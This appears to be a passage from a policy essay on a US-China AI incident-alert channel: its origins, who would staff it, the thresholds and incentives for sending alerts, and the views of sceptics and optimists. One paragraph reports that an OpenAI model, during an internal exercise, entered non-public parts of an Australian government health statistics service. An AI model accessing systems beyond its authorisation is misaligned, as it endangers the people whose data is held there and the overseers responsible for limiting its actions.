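Several unofficial groups had proposed something like the incident channel before Bessent did. The 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and Berkeley listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 recommended incident reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project to build a communications system for international crises.

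Bessent described a channel through which either government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. His wording suggests something closer to incident reporting than to a hotline, because the country whose system failed would have to tell its rival without being asked.

Official precedents were just as easy to find. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed to create a hotline for disputes over cybercrime. An American official who wanted a channel for AI could have adapted the 2015 agreement.

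The resemblance between the channel and the unofficial proposals is therefore weak evidence of influence. Someone might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that unofficial networks made a difference. The chance that the channel would resemble one of their proposals might be, say, 95% if they did and still 70% if they did not, because the groups had proposed so many things and hotlines are an obvious idea. The resemblance should then raise that person's estimate from 30% to only 37%.

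The most suggestive link between the unofficial and official talks concerns testing. Bessent gave his speech of 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had organised the unofficial meeting in Beijing in October 2025. The delegates there had recommended official talks about methods for testing AI, and Bessent now expected officials to exchange best practices for testing it. He may have got this from the delegates, but he had already talked about "best practices" in May, and a cabinet member might choose that audience for a speech about China anyway. The subjects he listed did not include the delegates' boldest proposal, that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

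The Brookings experts who praised the May agreement added that they had recently urged cooperation themselves. Their advice came before the agreement, but this doesn't show that anyone in the White House followed it.

There are at least three other explanations for the channel. One is that AI had become more alarming. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Protecting banks is part of his job, so he had an obvious motive for wanting early warning from China, regardless of who had suggested the channel.

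Trade bargaining is another. CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas the two countries' trade teams now coordinate talks on AI. The centre says this is because the trade teams already had a frequent and stable channel. With those teams coordinating, it expected the dialogue to cover export controls. But Greer kept controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen discussion of those controls.

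The change of teams also makes it somewhat less likely that the unofficial networks had influence. Track 2 participants had spent years briefing the Pentagon, the State Department and China's foreign ministry. By 2026 the officials who mattered most worked on finance and trade, so experts who knew the old officials would have had to build new relationships.

The third explanation is that both presidents wanted an agreement. The Lima statement, the May dialogue and the September channel all came out of meetings between presidents, when officials look for something that both can announce. Trade explains why Bessent and He took part, and the presidents' interest explains the timing, but neither explains why they chose an alert system. The cyber threat explains that choice better and is consistent with what Bessent said.

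The unofficial groups may still have made the choice easier by working out beforehand what such a channel could do. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the negotiators used that work. The best evidence would be a draft, a briefing note or a former official's account showing that the Treasury or the Chinese government got the proposal from a particular dialogue.

### Who would answer, and what would they say?

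In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The US and Chinese governments have yet to settle how they would handle a similar incident involving a health ministry database in Beijing.

OpenAI would have to notice the break-in and tell the American government. An American official would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report to China, and someone else would have to send the message. A Chinese official would then have to receive it, believe it and pass it on before anyone ordered retaliation. In their statements, the two governments do not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

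The threshold for sending an alert is difficult to set. If it is low, companies and officials will report so many harmless faults that the other side may stop reading the alerts closely. If it is high, the government may spend days deciding whether an incident qualifies, and the victim may find the intruder and draw its own conclusion before then. Christopher LaRoche, a security scholar cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

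A government must also want to send the alert. Let p be the probability that the rival would trace the incident anyway, L the damage from its anger at having been told nothing, and A the cost of admitting fault. The government gains from warning if

p × L > A.

If L is 10 and A is 2, a government should warn whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. The calculation leaves out the harm a warning might prevent, which would strengthen the case for warning. But it shows why a government is least likely to warn when the source of an incident is hard to trace, as it often is with software. The two governments could lower A by agreeing on a standard form and regularly sending warnings about minor incidents, so that a warning looked routine rather than like an admission of fault.

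A government that had attacked on purpose might also send a false alert, reporting an accident to delay retaliation, and a careful rival would know this. The delegates in Thailand concluded in 2024 that a claim of accident is credible only from a country that has already shown how it tests its systems. A working channel may therefore depend on the exchange about testing that Bessent described. It would also need evidence, such as records of what the model did, which might reveal how capable the model is.

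A communication channel also doesn't guarantee that either side will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the September agreement, the two sides also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which may help if both treat answering as an obligation and stop refusing calls to show displeasure.

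### Sceptics and optimists

Sceptics in the United States can point to Geneva, where the governments met, complained and did not meet again. They can also say that the new dialogue leaves out chips, the part of the competition both sides care about most. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the latest chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would all test the improvement in relations. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could obstruct even that.

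China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of stretching national security to interfere in technology trade. In Beijing's view, the United States wants information about dangerous Chinese models while denying China the chips to build better ones. That arrangement gives the United States more information and China little in return except calm relations, which may explain why Chinese statements about it are so brief.

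Hopeful analysts put more weight on the channels for regular contact than on the results so far. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". CGAIG (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and says the May summit moved AI into a more practical setting. Kelly and colleagues believe that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

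The hopeful reading is more convincing about preventing crises than about slowing the AI race. A channel that prevented one mistaken retaliation would justify years of meetings, even if both countries kept training larger models, and it doesn't require them to trust each other much. But its supporters are still judging a plan, because the governments agreed to it only in September and nobody has publicly reported a test message or a real alert.

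The sceptical reading is more convincing about restraint. Advocates could reasonably reply that a few months is too short for the official talks that resumed in 2026 to change policies that took years to make. That reply is weaker for the unofficial dialogues, which had been running since 2019 and had several years to influence export controls, spending and military plans.

The trade truce may provide an early test of the AI channel. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the presidents expect to meet in Miami in December. If the truce collapses and the same officials keep working out who answers the channel, that will show the channel can survive without a trade deal. If they stop, China and the United States will have lost their official contact on AI when each has more reason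 to suspect the other.
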